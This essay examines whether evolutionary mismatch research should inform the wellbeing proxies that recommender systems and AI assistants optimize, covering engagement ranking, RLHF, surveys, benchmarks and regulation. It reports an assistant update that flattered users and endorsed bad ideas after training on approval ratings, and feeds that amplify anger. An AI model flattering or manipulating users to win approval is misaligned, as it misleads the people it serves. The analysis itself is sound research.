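# Evolutionary mismatch research as evidence about what AI systems should count as wellbeing

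## What are evolutionary mismatch, wellbeing and a proxy?

Evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait that evolved in one environment is harmful in a newer one. Biologists have long known that natural selection can lag behind environmental change, and they called the result "adaptive lag". The word "mismatch" dates from 1988, according to Griffiths and Bourrat's *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch* (2023). The term spread through evolutionary medicine, where researchers use it to explain conditions such as type 2 diabetes, and psychologists have since extended it to loneliness, anxiety about status and the appeal of social media.

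That last extension brings the idea close to a problem in AI design. A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items such as videos or posts for each user. An AI assistant is a conversational system, such as a chatbot, that answers, advises or acts for a user. Developers tune both towards measured targets, and some want those targets to be closer to wellbeing, meaning how well a life goes for the person living it. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI development should treat human flourishing as a technical target. Anyone who agrees has to say what flourishing consists of and how a machine could track it. Mismatch research may help because it offers an account of which modern conditions are bad for people and why.

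### A trait and two environments

*Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (Lloyd, Rao and colleagues, 2024) defines mismatch in terms of a trait, T, and two environments. E1 is the ancestral environment, in which T evolved, and E2 is another environment, usually a newer one. A mismatch occurs when T does harm in E2 that it did not do in E1.

Their clearest example is aquatic insects, which find water by the polarised light it reflects. Here T is the attraction to that light, E1 is ponds and other bodies of water, and E2 is a landscape with solar panels. The panels produce the same cue more strongly than water does, so the insects prefer them, lay their eggs on them and leave no offspring. An artificial cue that triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural cue does is called a supernormal stimulus. Once researchers had identified the cue, they made the panels 10 to 26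 times less attractive by adding white, non-polarising borders.

The standard human example is the taste for sweet food. Newborn babies show it in their facial expressions and sucking, according to *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits*, so advertising explains little of it. In nature, sweetness comes mostly from honey and fruit. *The Human Sweet Tooth* explains that a sweet taste therefore signals calories, and also safety, because sweet things are rarely poisonous. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (Yong, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes the trait as an if-then rule: if there is sweet food, then eat it immediately. That was a good rule where food was scarce, but in a shop full of soft drinks and confectionery it leads people to consume too many calories and few nutrients. High intakes of free sugars, roughly those added to food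 plus those in honey, syrups and juices, are associated with tooth decay and excess weight, according to the review *Liking for Sweet Taste, Sweet Food Intakes, and Sugar Intakes*. In the UK, only 9% of children and 19% of adults keep within the recommended amount.

Even for unhealthy eating, mismatch may be only one of several causes. *Is eating behavior manipulated by the gastrointestinal microbiota?* argues that scarcity in the ancestral past is not enough to explain unhealthy eating, and considers whether gut microbes also influence what people want to eat.

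*The evolutionary mismatch hypothesis* (Li, van Vugt and Colarelli, 2018) sorts mismatches by how the inputs that a trait responds to have changed. An input can go missing. Much of modern life takes place indoors under artificial light, so people get far less daylight than they once did and have few distant things to look at. Eyes that develop while focusing at short range tend to become short-sighted, and short sight is less common among people who are active outdoors. An input can also become stronger or more plentiful, as sugar has.

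Mismatch can also arise when a cue stops signalling what it used to. Sea turtle hatchlings crawl towards light, which on a dark beach meant the surface of the sea. Where there are houses behind the beach, their lights draw the hatchlings inland, where they die. Sweetness has been both intensified and separated from what it signalled, since a can of soda has the taste of ripe fruit without the vitamins. Li and colleagues add that a response can stay the same while its consequences change. Following tall, strong men made sense when leaders led hunts and fights, but it is a poor way to choose the head of a company.

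Lloyd and colleagues insist that researchers must define E1, the ancestral environment, separately for each trait, because traits differ so much in age. Some genes that affect human appetite are so old that nematode worms share them, whereas the ability of some adults to digest milk is recent and evolved at least twice, in Europe and in Africa. E1 is therefore not a single time or place such as "the Stone Age" or "the savannah". Griffiths and Bourrat treat it as a set of parameters in a model of natural selection, a weighted sum of all the environments that a population occupied while the trait was evolving. Those parameters can be hard to establish for human psychology, so critics have dismissed some mismatch claims as just-so stories.

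Not everything unpleasant about modern life is a mismatch. Yong and colleagues point out that anxiety in the face of a threat and pain after a loss can be evolved responses working normally. People presumably felt both in E1.

### Fitness and wellbeing

"Harmful" needs a standard. Griffiths and Bourrat make this explicit by including a utility function, f, in their definition. Put into the letters of Lloyd and colleagues, a trait is mismatched to its new environment when

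f(T, E2) < f(T, E1)

That is, the trait does worse by the measure f in the new environment than it would in the old one. The measure f is called the currency of the comparison. In biology the currency is usually fitness, which is success in surviving and leaving descendants. The formula allows other currencies, and a different one can reverse the result.

Li and colleagues give examples of how fitness and wellbeing can diverge. Eating a lot of processed sugar harms both, but birth control lowers fitness while giving people who do not want children what they want. Favouring relatives over better-qualified colleagues can raise fitness and still be undesirable. Lloyd and colleagues allow "detrimental" to refer to welfare as well as fitness, since a disease that strikes late in life may be well worth curing even if it does not reduce how many descendants its victims have. Morris (2019), in *Be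 fruitful and multiply*, cautions that natural selection operates on fitness, not health, and proposes using mismatch as a heuristic to narrow the search for medical interventions. This caution applies even more to wellbeing, which is broader than health. A finding that a modern condition reduces fitness has no bearing on wellbeing unless someone also shows that the condition makes people's lives go worse for them.

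### What makes a life go well

Philosophers use "wellbeing" only for what is good for a person in itself. Money is good for people only as a means, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* adds that what is good for someone may differ from what is morally good. For example, a gift to charity may be admirable and leave the giver no better off. Philosophers agree on little else about wellbeing. Most of those who developed the main theories were not thinking about software, so what an AI system should measure under each theory is largely a matter of inference.

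Hedonism is the view that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give its user any experiences they liked, all of them illusory. Many people think plugging in for life would be a mistake. An AI system that used the hedonist definition would estimate how pleasant its users' time is, perhaps by asking them at intervals how they feel. Psychologists have proposed one such measure, the U-index, which records how much time a person spends in an unpleasant state.

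On desire theories, a person's life goes better the more they get what they want. Economists adopted this view partly because choices seem to reveal desires, which makes desires measurable. Derek Parfit's counterexample is a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, with a free and unlimited supply. The addict's desire is satisfied every day, but it is hard to see how that makes their life better. Many desire theorists therefore count only what people want for their lives as a whole, or what they would want if fully informed. An engineer might be able to rely on a log of choices if every desire counts, but if only considered desires count, the system has to find out people's reflective preferences, meaning what they want after thinking it over rather than what they do on impulse.

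Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people regardless of what they feel or want. A system built on such a theory would track items on the list, such as time with friends or things learned. Its designers would have to defend the list to users who reject it, even though the list may include autonomy.

On another view, which goes back to Aristotle, people do well by fulfilling their nature. Philosophers often class this as an objective list theory, but it adds a reason why things belong on the list. Haybron (2008), in *Happiness, the Self and Human Flourishing*, defends a version centred on self-fulfilment. A system using the Aristotelian version would look for signs that people are exercising human capacities, while one using Haybron's would need to know what suits the particular person. The view seems to fit mismatch research because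 both refer to human nature, but whether an evolved function can define what is good is a separate dispute.

The disagreement between these theories often doesn't matter in practice. Someone who is exhausted and friendless, and wishes to be neither, is probably doing badly on all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) describes a harder case, the passive but contented couch potato. He enjoys his evenings and is getting what he wants, so hedonists and desire theorists have little to object to, but Aristotelians would deny that he is doing well. If he spent those evenings on an endless video feed, whether a recommender system should keep showing him videos would depend on which theory it followed.

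### Why a system needs a proxy

To optimize is to score each option with a number and choose the one that scores best. A video recommender, for example, predicts a score for each candidate video and puts the highest at the top. The system has to compute this score from the data it has, which includes minutes watched but not how well the viewer's life is going. Extra sensors would not fill this gap, because no instrument measures even pleasure directly, as Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. However good its developer's intentions, a system meant to promote wellbeing must therefore use a wellbeing proxy, a measurable quantity that takes the place of the wellbeing it cannot observe.

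Subjective wellbeing, meaning people's own reports of their life satisfaction and feelings, is also a proxy. It is probably the most natural candidate, but it has known weaknesses. Some research suggests that people judge their life satisfaction on the spot, so the weather or finding a coin can change their answer, though psychologists still disagree about how much this matters. A cancer patient may also report more satisfaction than before the diagnosis, out of gratitude or a change of perspective, while believing that he is worse off.

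Gabriel and colleagues judge a proxy by its construct validity, which is how closely it relates to the thing it stands for, and they note that valid measures are often hard to collect. Income is easy to record but often fails to translate into life satisfaction. Health can be a weak proxy even near the end of life. In one study they cite, illness accounted for only 20% of the variation in reported wellbeing. They also warn that most existing measures rest on correlations. If people who sleep longer report better lives because contented people sleep well, an assistant that urges its users to go to bed will not improve their lives. By Goodhart's law, a proxy also tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes it.

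*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes how platforms already treat engagement, measured by clicks, shares and viewing time, as a proxy for what people value and for their wellbeing.

The taste for sugar is similar. Sweetness was a reliable sign of nutritious food when the sweet things around were fruit and honey. Then manufacturers learned to make food sweet without making it nutritious. The analogy is loose, since nobody chose sweetness as a measure, but it shows how a good proxy can stay the same and still fail when the environment changes.

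### The question

Few works connect mismatch research with what AI systems should optimize. Lerman uses mismatch to explain why emotionally charged content is so engaging, but turns to surveys of considered preferences and direct measures of wellbeing for better measurement. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) contrasts the gradual feedback amid which minds developed with the speed of AI-mediated information, and recommends stronger human oversight. Neither work uses mismatch findings to choose the measure itself.

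Two questions bear on whether findings about sleep, sedentary work, social isolation and novelty-driven media should help set the wellbeing proxies that recommender systems and AI assistants optimize. The empirical question is whether these conditions harm people and whether mismatch is the reason. The evaluative question is whether a designer can infer from these claims, if true, what to optimize. Answering one question does not settle the other. Loneliness might deserve a place in the measure even if the evolutionary account of it is wrong, because lonely people would still be harmed. A perfectly documented mismatch, such as the one between contraception and reproductive fitness, might give a designer no reason to change anything.

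## What do recommender systems and AI assistants optimize now?

Most large platforms rank their feeds mainly by predicted engagement with each item. Developers of AI assistants rely heavily on people's judgements of which answers are better. Both have added other measures in recent years, some of which they present as closer to what is good for users.

### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens X, formerly Twitter, the software gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from elsewhere. It discards duplicates, old posts and posts by blocked accounts. A model then predicts how likely the person is to take each of 15 actions on each remaining post. X (2026) lists these actions, which include liking, replying, sharing and lingering, as well as four signs of dislike, such as blocking the author. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the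 results:

score = w₁ × P(action₁) + w₂ × P(action₂) + … + w₁₅ × P(action₁₅)

Likes and shares have positive weights in a post's score, while blocks and reports have negative ones. After some adjustments, for example to stop one author from filling the feed, the highest-scoring posts go to the top.

Here is an invented example with three actions. A like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a report −50.

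| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.20 + 0.10 − 0 = 0.30 |
| An insulting political post | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.05 + 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.45 |

The insulting post comes first, even though the reader is four times as likely to like the photo. If the designers lowered the weight of a reply below 7, the photo would come first with the same predictions, so the order depends on how much the designers value replies.

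X's overview gives no values for its weights, but Twitter published some in 2023. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answered counted as much as 75. *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that negative feedback also had a high weight and that platforms often change their weights.

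Companies choose the weights to serve broader goals. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop of academics and staff from seven major platforms. Engineers typically test a new ranking formula on some users for a week or two before launch. They may also withhold changes from a group of users for six to twelve months and compare that group with everyone else. Above these tests are company-wide goals, such as revenue and the number of daily users. "The platform maximizes engagement" can therefore refer to the formula, the test or the company's goal. Ranking by predicted engagement does keep people on the platform longer. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months.

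The last step is retraining, when the system updates its predictions using data on what people did with the posts they saw. Retraining can make a well-meant change fail. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a campaign on a Chinese short-video app with over 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the platform added a small bonus to these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m., until one of them had appeared in the user's feed.

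Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the bonus ended. Luo and colleagues think the system had been showing some people less celebrity content than they would watch. They suggest that people's responses to the bedtime reminders revealed this, and that the system then recommended more celebrity content, which kept people up. The researchers infer this from changes in the mix of videos in people's feeds.

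### What platforms have added to engagement

Many platforms also score items for quality, for instance by predicting whether they are clickbait. Ranking by these scores can reduce engagement at first but increase it later. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above the comparison group's.

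Platforms have also added surveys. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already asking users about individual items and training models to predict how users they had not asked would answer. One platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. People also respond differently depending on the wording, such as "Do you like this post?" or "Is this post good for the world?"

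Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a recent system of this kind. Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. A small model learns to predict the answers, and the ranking formula uses its predictions as one more input. In a test with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Meta also counts the 5.2% rise in total engagement as a success.

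Another group at Meta designed its survey question to predict whether people would come back. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked viewers how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding the answers to a model of next-day return raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Neither answers to "Was this video worth your time?" nor answers about interests improved it significantly. When the team used the new question in ranking for 14 days, "not interested" responses fell by 2.6% and sessions per user rose by 0.03%.

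Knowing whether people found a video worthwhile barely improved predictions of whether they would return the next day. A company that selects survey questions by how well they predict retention will tend to discard questions about value. In Parfit's example, the daily drug does not improve the addict's life, but the addict would presumably answer "very likely" to the question about returning.

In 2018, Facebook began the best-known attempt to rank content for something closer to wellbeing. Mark Zuckerberg announced that product teams' goal would change from finding relevant content to "helping you have more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He expected time on the site to fall in the short term. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the change was partly a response to research suggesting that content from brands and publishers did less for people's wellbeing than posts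 by friends and family.

The company then needed a way to measure "meaningful". Its new metric gave points for likes, comments and replies to event invitations, adjusted for the relationship between the people involved, according to the broadcaster KVIA. An internal note from 2019 found that the metric had quickly helped with Facebook's engagement problem. But comments can be hostile, and the Wall Street Journal (2021) described an email in which Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained that BuzzFeed's posts on self-care and animals were having trouble getting attention while divisive material about race did well. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's summary of the Journal's reporting, Facebook's own researchers thought the changes were making the feed "an angrier place", and publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage. Fox Business reported that Facebook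 defended the change and attributed partisan divisions to history.

Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and compared the general wellbeing of those who had the new ranking with that of a group that had gone six months without it. Cunningham and colleagues report no difference between the groups, which is typical, since even large ranking changes usually move broad measures of wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations. They warn against concluding that platforms have no effect on wellbeing. For example, ranking also changes what publishers produce, and that content reaches everyone, including the comparison group.

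### Engagement against stated preferences

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether Twitter's engagement ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm chose for them. The researchers also retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed together and answered questions about every tweet, including how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

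The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to political opponents (0.24). Readers felt angrier (0.27) but also slightly happier (0.12), and they felt worse about the other political side. They liked the algorithm's choices only slightly more overall (0.06), and they liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones (by 0.18). Twitter's internal experiments had shown that the algorithm increased time on the platform, so users' behaviour and stated preferences seem to differ for political content.

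The team also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of their roughly twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, and it made readers happier. It did this mostly by removing tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on opponents stayed at about the same level. The evidence is limited because the pool was small and the algorithm had already picked about half of it. A quick answer about one tweet is also weak evidence of what someone would prefer on reflection. Even so, asking people what they want clearly produces a different feed from predicting what they will do, and a feed people prefer may still harm how they see their opponents.

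Of this work on ranking, the study by Milli and colleagues comes closest to a mismatch argument. They set out to test a theory by Brady and others, who suggest that people may have evolved to attend to prestigious, moral, emotional and in-group information because doing so was useful, and that engagement algorithms now exploit this tendency. The audit supports the claim that the algorithm amplifies emotional content, but it did not test where people's tendency to attend to such information came from. The researchers also did not use an evolutionary account to design their alternative feed.

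### What assistants learn from ratings

Developers train assistants partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the standard version, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score r that fits these choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answer A scores 2 points more than answer B, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 88% of the time. The developers then adjust the assistant to produce higher-scoring answers. They also use signals such as whether a program runs correctly or whether an answer follows written principles.

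The ratings come right after an answer, or after one conversation at most. Denton, Davani and colleagues, all at Google, object in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) that this treats what people prefer in the moment as a proxy for what will benefit them later. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI first made the doctors more productive and then gradually eroded their expertise. A rating collected in the first week would have captured only the gain. They acknowledge that training is not the only cause of such effects, and much of their paper concerns risks rather than measured harm.

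On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users found that the new version flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. Together with other changes, it said, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the update anyway. The company had used people's approval both to train the model and as much of its evidence that the training had worked.

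In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, from August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cares less about how much time people spend on ChatGPT than about whether they leave having done what they came to do. It also said it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. Later that year, OpenAI added emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety tests.

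In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing and to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about us is. It considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, which is close to a desire theory that counts only considered desires. Anthropic also warns against paternalism and draws on humanity's accumulated wisdom about what makes someone a good presence in another person's life. Neither company's statement defines wellbeing as a quantity that outsiders could check.

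*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) proposes contacting consenting users days or weeks after a conversation. Researchers could use existing questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, at first only to evaluate assistants and later, if the measures prove valid, to train them.

### Benchmarks for wellbeing

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is one of the newest and largest tests, combining 809 criteria from 26 benchmarks. For each criterion, a language model plays a teenager or an adult who talks to the assistant for up to six turns and tries to draw out a failure. In one scenario, a student choosing between a design course and a programming course presses the assistant to decide. The assistant passes if it still invites the student to weigh the options. Another language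 model grades the assistant, and in a sample of cases it agreed with the majority of human experts 83.3% of the time.

Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. They did worst on learning, where they avoided harmful behaviour, such as doing a student's work, only 16.3% of the time. The simulated users pushed hard, so the models probably fail less often in ordinary use. No real person took part in the conversations, so the benchmark can show whether an assistant behaves in ways that experts consider good for people, but it can't show whether the assistant improved anyone's life.

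ImpactBench draws on several psychological theories, including self-determination theory, according to which people need autonomy, competence and good relationships. It also uses the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's account of flourishing, which includes health, meaning, close relationships and financial stability. Its standard is closest to what philosophers call an objective list, since an assistant can fail for doing exactly what the user asked for and enjoyed. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, one of the 26 sources, also uses a list, with seven dimensions, but it scores single answers rather than conversations. HumanAgencyBench focuses on the user's agency, testing for example whether an assistant leaves important decisions to the user. HumaneBench scores answers against principles of humane technology, which also come from its designers rather than from users' ratings.

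Any list of wellbeing criteria has to be based on something. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) bases its standard on a religious tradition that many users do not share. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept that no definitive list is possible and let outside experts and affected communities propose criteria supported by evidence. That process could admit a criterion based on mismatch research, but the psychological theories they name as foundations do not depend on claims about ancestral environments.

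### What the law requires

Legislators have mostly regulated particular designs. The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce serious risks to users' physical and mental wellbeing and offer a version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. In 2024 TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw from the EU a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the Act, citing infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the personalised feed. It criticised the company for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spend on the app at night. TikTok can respond before any final decision.

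In the United States, the main rules on feeds come from the states and protect minors. California's SB 976 and New York's SAFE for Kids Act, both from 2024, restrict "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. Both laws define an addictive feed mainly as one that uses data about the user to select content, so they can apply to a company without any evidence that its feed is addictive. New York's Act also restricts notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. The Act takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the rules. Industry groups have challenged such laws as limits on free speech. In September 2025, a federal appeals court left most of California's law standing but blocked a provision on displaying like counts.

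A New York law in force since November 2025 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements. It also requires operators to remind users they know are minors at least every three hours to take a break, and it lets people harmed by violations sue.

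Courts have also begun to accept that companies may be liable for how they design their products. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, and declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used their apps heavily since childhood.

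These laws refer to health, compulsion and the protection of children, and are not based on claims about human evolution. They also leave companies to decide what to optimize. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out that a ban on promoting false information does not tell a news recommender which true stories to select. Similarly, a platform that dropped autoplay and night-time notifications would still need some score for ranking videos.

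## Why might mismatch findings bear on what these systems should optimize?

Recommender systems learn mainly from what people do, and AI assistants learn partly from quick ratings. Both therefore depend on people's immediate choices reflecting what is good for them. Mismatch research may help show where those choices don't.

### The argument from unreliable choice

Nobody seems to have set out the whole argument in print, but philosophers, economists and psychologists have supplied most of its parts:

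1. What people choose is evidence of what is good for them only where the processes behind their choices track what is good for them.
2. Many of those processes are evolved responses to cues, such as sweetness, that used to accompany something beneficial.
3. A mismatch finding picks out conditions in which such a response no longer has its old effects, so it may also have stopped tracking what is good for people.
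4. In those conditions, behaviour is probably weaker evidence of wellbeing than it is elsewhere.
5. A system that aims at wellbeing should give weaker evidence less weight and look for better evidence.

Such a system should therefore rely less on users' behaviour under mismatched conditions, and should measure what that behaviour doesn't show, such as whether they get enough sleep.

The first premise comes from the philosophy of economics. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences in Welfare Economics*, argues that getting what one prefers can be evidence of wellbeing but does not constitute it. According to Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, it is evidence only if people have true beliefs about their options, are competent judges of what is good for them, and choose with their own wellbeing in view. Someone who knows that smoking is bad for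 her but keeps smoking from weakness of will fails the last condition. So does someone who gives her sandwich to a starving stranger, which shows that a choice can be poor evidence of wellbeing without being a mistake.

To work out where the conditions hold, Hausman relies on platitudes, such as the claim that illness makes people worse off. Hersch replies that platitudes settle only the easy cases, and that they support other measures, such as life-satisfaction surveys, just as well as they support choices. If Hersch is right, choices have no special authority that a designer would overrule by measuring sleep as well as clicks. But the designer also has no rule for resolving conflicts between the two measures. Mismatch research could supply a reason to discount clicks in particular cases, though neither philosopher proposes this.

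Premise 3 is the weakest. Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, defines mismatch as a change in the environment that stops a trait from producing its "selected effects", the effects for which natural selection favoured it. This definition leaves out welfare, so it covers contraception even when a couple's decision to use it is good evidence of what suits them.

Choices can also fail to serve wellbeing when there is no mismatch. Economists distinguish decision utility, which drives choices, from experienced utility, which is how the results feel. Robson and Samuelson (2011) offer an evolutionary account of why the two can differ. If natural selection shaped people's wants by their effects on fitness, even in the ancestral environment people may have wanted some things that did not make them happy. A mismatch is therefore a warning sign that choice and wellbeing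 may have diverged, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to diverge.

### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how a well-meaning platform can go wrong by trusting users' behaviour as a guide to what they want. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take it away.

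In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's interests count as the user's real interests. The user looks at a series of items, such as videos. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- W is what the reflective self could have gained by spending that time on something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
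- p is the probability that an item grips the impulsive self, which then goes straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. Until the reflective self has had enough, the user views 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the user stays only for as long as each item grips the impulsive self, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average. These extra items are worth nothing to the reflective self and cost W each. The expected number of items viewed, T, and the expected benefit to the user, S, are therefore:

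T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, and does so only if S is not negative.

The term p/(1 − p) raises T and lowers S. If the platform makes its videos moreish enough to keep the user for one more item, T goes up by 1 and S goes down by W. If the platform keeps adjusting p to lengthen visits, T rises until S reaches zero. Past that point, the user stops coming and T drops to zero. The value of p that maximizes use is therefore the one at which the user gets no benefit from visiting.

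Here is an invented case with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8:

| p | Videos viewed (T) | Benefit to the user (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Now suppose the platform leaves p at 0 and makes videos that hold the reflective self's interest for longer, so that q rises to 0.9. The user again views 10 videos, but the benefit is 10 rather than 0. Because the viewing record is the same in both cases, the platform can't use it to tell which kind of improvement it has made.

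Moreish content can benefit users in this model. If moreish videos are also more enjoyable, so that v rises by 0.8 × p, the user in this example does best when p is 0.5, with a benefit of 6. A platform that removed everything moreish would leave that user slightly worse off. Viewing time can also mislead when nobody is acting on impulse, for instance when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing use comes close to maximizing benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value.

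The model is theoretical, and it assumes that users correctly estimate what a visit will bring them, which many people probably can't do as well. There is some experimental evidence of a similar split in people's responses to AI assistants. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a language model that differed in how strongly they encouraged a personal relationship. Participants talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

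At the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Over the same month, participants became sadder about their conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the more relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" becoming separate from "liking". Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. That is not evidence of harm, but the results, which don't depend on a theory of human evolution, suggest that a developer who relied on first-day ratings would overestimate how much people will go on liking a friendly assistant.

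### Work that applies mismatch to AI

Two conceptual papers apply mismatch to AI. Lerman first argues that quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are more frequent and vary less from person to person. A system that learns to predict behaviour will therefore learn mostly about these reactions, even if nobody intended it to.

Lerman uses mismatch to explain why some of these reactions are so strong. People tend to watch and copy successful individuals, which was an efficient way to learn skills in ancestral environments. A feed can now show them any number of idealized bodies and lifestyles. When viewers respond with envy, the system registers engagement and recommends more of the same. Lerman suggests that this contributes to eating disorders, and cites evidence that a short-video platform recommends more dieting content to vulnerable users.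 She also accepts that researchers still dispute whether social media causes mental illness.

Brady and other psychologists had earlier described a similar process, which they also called "functional misalignment". According to a Scientific American account of their work, prestige becomes a poor sign of success on social media because people can fake it. This is a mismatch in which a cue no longer signals what it used to.

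If Lerman is right, collecting more clicks won't help, because the extra data will have the same bias. Predicting clicks more accurately could even make matters worse. But this conclusion rests on the statistical point about bias, which would hold even if people had learned all their quick reactions in childhood, and mismatch explains only which reactions are strong.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Fundamental Motives, and Evolutionary Mismatch*, Lim, Yong and Tan (2025) examine five evolved motives (self-protection, finding a partner, keeping one, status and affiliation). They argue that some characteristics of AI help people pursue goals such as finding a partner or gaining status, while others mislead or frustrate evolved motives. Ancestral humans would have met a few dozen potential partners in a lifetime. Someone who scrolls through AI-generated pictures of attractive people may feel that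 there are thousands, and so become reluctant to commit, although the number of people they could meet has not changed. But one study found that people desired their real partners more after flirting with a virtual character.

Their framework can explain opposite reactions to a chatbot. If people distrust it, they may be treating it as a threatening stranger, and if they grow attached to it, it may have triggered the motives that normally bind people together. Unless researchers say in advance which cues will trigger which motive, the framework will fit almost any response.

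The framework also doesn't settle what the remedy should be. Lim and colleagues suggest that designers could reduce distrust by making AI seem more like a member of the user's own group. Whether this would be good for users depends on whether their distrust is justified. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the friendlier models increased attachment without a measurable benefit. Lim and colleagues recommend comparing wellbeing over time and across societies that have adopted AI to different degrees. Such comparisons would be useful, but societies that adopt AI quickly also differ in wealth, work and many other ways.

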